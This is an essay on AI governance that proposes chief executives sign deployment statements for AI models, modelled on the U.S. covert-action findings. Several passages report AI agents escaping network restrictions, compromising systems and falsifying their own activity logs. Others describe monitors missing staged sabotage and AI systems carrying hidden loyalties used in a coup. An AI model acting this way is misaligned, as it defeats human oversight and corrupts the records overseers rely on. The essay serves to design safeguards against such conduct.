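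The trigger comes largely from the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which also covered use inside the company. The bill exempted testing, which now looks like a mistake. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount a 2026 incident in which AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of both OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. A signature would have recorded who judged the test environment secure enough, though it would not have stopped the agents, because nobody had chosen to let them out.

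The ban on delegation closes a common gap. Microsoft's framework, for example, lets executive officers "or their delegates" make the final decision on deployment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) still gave the company a score of 75 percent for clearly defining who owns each risk.

The statement records that the chief executive decided to deploy the model on the basis of specified evidence. The signatory does not have to certify that the model is safe, which nobody could honestly do. The company could identify the exact model with a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Forethought recommends storing such fingerprints in several places to detect tampering.

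Presidents may approve urgent operations orally at first, but companies seldom have a comparable reason to rush a model's release. They may need to repair a model quickly, so an emergency exception should cover only changes that add or restore a safeguard.

Updates are the hardest part to draft. SB 1047 did not require a new statement for a modified version of a model that an officer had already covered, including a version combined with other software or given limited further training. A company could therefore have given a model access to customers' bank accounts under the old signature. The U.S. Code takes a better approach for covert action, because the duty to notify Congress depends on how significant a new step is. The draft similarly bases the need for a new signature on what an update lets the model do, so a company could fix errors or improve the model's writing without one.

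The regulator and the auditor each receive a copy of the statement but cannot veto it. Sending it to both is safer than sending it only to the regulator, which may be friendly to the company or under political pressure. Developers may soon have suitable auditors anyway. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has told them to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

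The ban on secret loyalty also has a parallel in the U.S. Code, which prohibits covert actions intended to influence American politics or public opinion. A president cannot make such an operation lawful by signing a finding, and there should likewise be some kinds of model that a chief executive cannot approve.

### One invented release

Suppose a company called Northfield has built Corvus, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Its chief executive, Maria Lind, signs a statement on 2 March that lets employees use Corvus to write code. On 8 April she signs another for a public release. Customers may use Corvus to check their own software, but a person must approve each action it takes on a network. In the second statement, Lind also discloses that Northfield's monitoring system missed six of 200 staged sabotage attempts.

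The head of safety refuses to sign because of those six misses, but the board votes five to two to go ahead. The regulator and the auditor return their receipts on 9 April, and engineers open access the next day. Nobody outside Northfield has the power to stop the release. But if Corvus later sabotages a customer's network, Lind cannot claim she never heard of the weakness, and nobody at Northfield can destroy the only record of the refusal.

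Suppose the statement had approved Corvus for "appropriate business uses". In June the product team lets the model act on customers' networks without supervision and argues that the statement covers this. The clause requires a list of permitted uses, so the regulator or the auditor could reject the wording in April, and a careful engineer could refuse to make the change in June. If none of them objects, Lind will have given the same kind of broad approval that George W. Bush gave the CIA in 2001, and she can say she never meant to include unsupervised access.

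A late signature would be easy to catch in a public release. If Lind signed on 12 April and wrote 8 April on the document, the receipts would show the true order. Early use inside the company is harder to detect because outsiders cannot see when employees started. Investigators would need computer logs, and during the OpenAI incident some agents falsified their own activity logs, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Northfield could also describe early use as testing. An auditor with independent logs might notice this, but a regulator with only the statement would not.

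If Lind left in July, her successor could rely on her approval for 30 days. After that he would have to sign a new statement or withdraw the model. The regulator would easily notice a missing signature, since companies announce new chief executives. It would find it much harder to tell whether the successor had thought about the decision or just copied Lind's text, and the list of what he had read would help only if someone checked it.

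### How a chief executive differs from a president

A president wins a national election and answers to a Congress that voters elect separately, while a chief executive answers to a board that he or she may control. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds more than half the votes at Meta. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Three of the four directors who removed him then left the board. A copy held only by directors would therefore offer little protection against a powerful chief executive.

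Prosecutors can charge a company and its executives far more easily than they can charge a president, so a personal penalty could deter a chief executive more. Personal penalties also matter more in the corporate case, because a company cannot go to prison and may treat a fine as a business expense.

Congress can enforce the rule on findings through its control of public money. An AI company spends its own money, so a regulator would have to find violations and impose fines.

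A covert action usually has a particular aim, whereas a general-purpose model has many uses that its developer cannot predict. Developers also change their models continuously. If every change needed a signature, the chief executive would soon stop reading what they signed. If few changes needed one, a series of small changes could produce a model that nobody had approved. The yearly expiry in the draft limits how far a model can drift from its last statement, though AI models can still change a lot in a year.

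Some releases also cannot be reversed. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights, it cannot recall other people's copies. The Future of Life Institute would hold a developer that publishes weights liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm. A deployment statement for published weights would have to cover what people might do after removing the safeguards.

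The comparison with covert action fits best when a company uses a model internally, because the public can see that a company has released a model but may not know that it is already using a more capable one internally.

### Practical objections

A company could still find a scapegoat by naming someone with little power as chief executive while a founder or main shareholder makes the decisions. The law could require a signature from anyone who can overrule the chief executive. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to publish a map showing who holds each power and who can override them. The map would show an arrangement made openly, but not instructions given in private.

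Staff might tell the signatory less, to protect the chief executive or to get a product out. To counter this, a rule could require staff to send test results to the auditor and the chief executive at the same time, and penalise a signatory who carelessly failed to ask. If staff hid an entire project, it would have no statement, and the engineers asked to deploy the model could notice that the receipts were missing. The list of documents read would also narrow later arguments about what the signatory knew. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had not known that a company was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, and a member of Congress accused him of "very willful blindness", according to Hashim and colleagues.

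Signing could become a routine that nobody thinks about. The draft tries to prevent this by reserving the signature for major changes and by making the signatory face any refusal from the head of safety. Rosenbacke and colleagues usefully suggest counting how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. If the count stayed at zero for years, the signature would probably have become a formality. A company could inflate the count with trivial changes, so the auditor would have to check some of them.

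Too much caution could delay models that help doctors or people defending computer networks. Rosenbacke and colleagues assert that signing does not slow surgeons, pilots, auditors or judges, but they offer no measurements. They also mention surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients, which suggests that personal exposure can make professionals too careful. The draft therefore does not punish a reasonable decision that turns out badly. Large developers already write risk reports before major releases, so much of the paperwork exists. A nervous chief executive might still wait for another month of tests, and nobody knows how often this would happen or how much the extra tests would help.

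In the United States, a company could argue that the duty violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. Courts have long let governments require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. But in August 2024 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking a California requirement that online businesses report on how their services might harm children. The court thought the requirement was probably unconstitutional because it forced companies to give opinions on a disputed subject.

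That reasoning threatens any requirement that an executive assess how dangerous a model is, including the one in SB 1047. A duty to record who decided, when, what they read and what the tests showed would be easier to defend. The required description of what would make the company withdraw the model is more open to legal challenge. Legislators could put the legally riskier parts in a separate section, so that the rest would survive if a court struck them down. The government could also make signed statements a condition of its own AI contracts, although the Constitution limits such conditions too.

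### A leader who expects to win

A signature deters people who fear having to answer for a decision later. A chief executive who expects to control the board, the regulator or even the government afterwards has little to fear. Such a leader could ignore the duty to sign, sign a false statement, or sign openly and dare anyone to object.

Forethought describes how an attempt to seize power might begin inside an AI company. The chief executive replaces employees with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. Each generation passes this loyalty to the next. Eventually the armed forces buy the disloyal systems, which carry out a coup. No deployment statement would mention the hidden loyalty, and the systems might pass every test that the statement listed.

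The best reply is that the signature also affects people other than the signatory. A chief executive cannot personally train a model, copy it to new servers and turn off the monitoring. As long as employees do these jobs, they can refuse to act without a valid statement. John McMahon thought poorly of the Iran arms sales, but he insisted on a finding without having to prove them wrong. Similarly, an engineer would have to prove only that there were no receipts or that the statement did not cover the job, not that the chief executive was planning a coup.

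A clear rule also makes it easier for people to refuse together, because everyone asked to deploy a model without receipts would have the same legal reason to refuse and the same protection. An engineer who objects on moral grounds may be alone. The leader would then have to find people willing to break the law or lie in writing while courts and regulators still had power. Forethought suggests that leaders might consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. If so, an early obstacle could matter even if it would not stop a determined plotter later.

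But this reply holds only if the leader needs people who are willing to refuse. North and Poindexter carried out the diversion without a finding because nobody whose help they needed insisted on one. Morton Thiokol found another manager to sign when Allan McDonald would not. OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 that they could decide who ran the company, but they used that power to restore the chief executive against the board's wishes. They may have been right, but employees will not always side with the people who are supposed to check their leader.

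AI could also make the subordinates unnecessary. Forethought points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and that advanced AI could replace them with systems loyal to one person. Today's models already seem more compliant than people in at least one respect. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, language models carried out requests for full cheating far more often than human agents did. If AI agents did most of the training and deployment of models, few people would be left to ask executives for a signature.

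A company could build the refusal into its computers instead. Forethought wants different human teams to control different stages of development even after AI can do all the work. Similarly, a digital lock could keep a model off the servers that run it until the chief executive, the security team and the outside auditor had each entered a key. Forethought also recommends AI systems that refuse to help people get around security and that alert outsiders if someone asks for help with a coup. Those systems could also check for the receipts.

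But the company could retrain such a system, and a chief executive who controlled the security team could order the team to change the lock. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but notes that some, such as government oversight, are beyond one leader's control. At least one key would therefore have to stay outside the company. The auditor could then veto any release. That is a much larger power than receiving a copy, and it would need its own rules on delays and appeals.

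Giving the government the only outside key would also be unsafe, because Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. A president working with a chief executive could have the regulator approve whatever they wanted. Dividing the outside keys between an independent auditor and a bipartisan body would be safer. Companies would need to install this lock while they still depended on human engineers, since a chief executive who no longer needed them would have little reason to agree to it.
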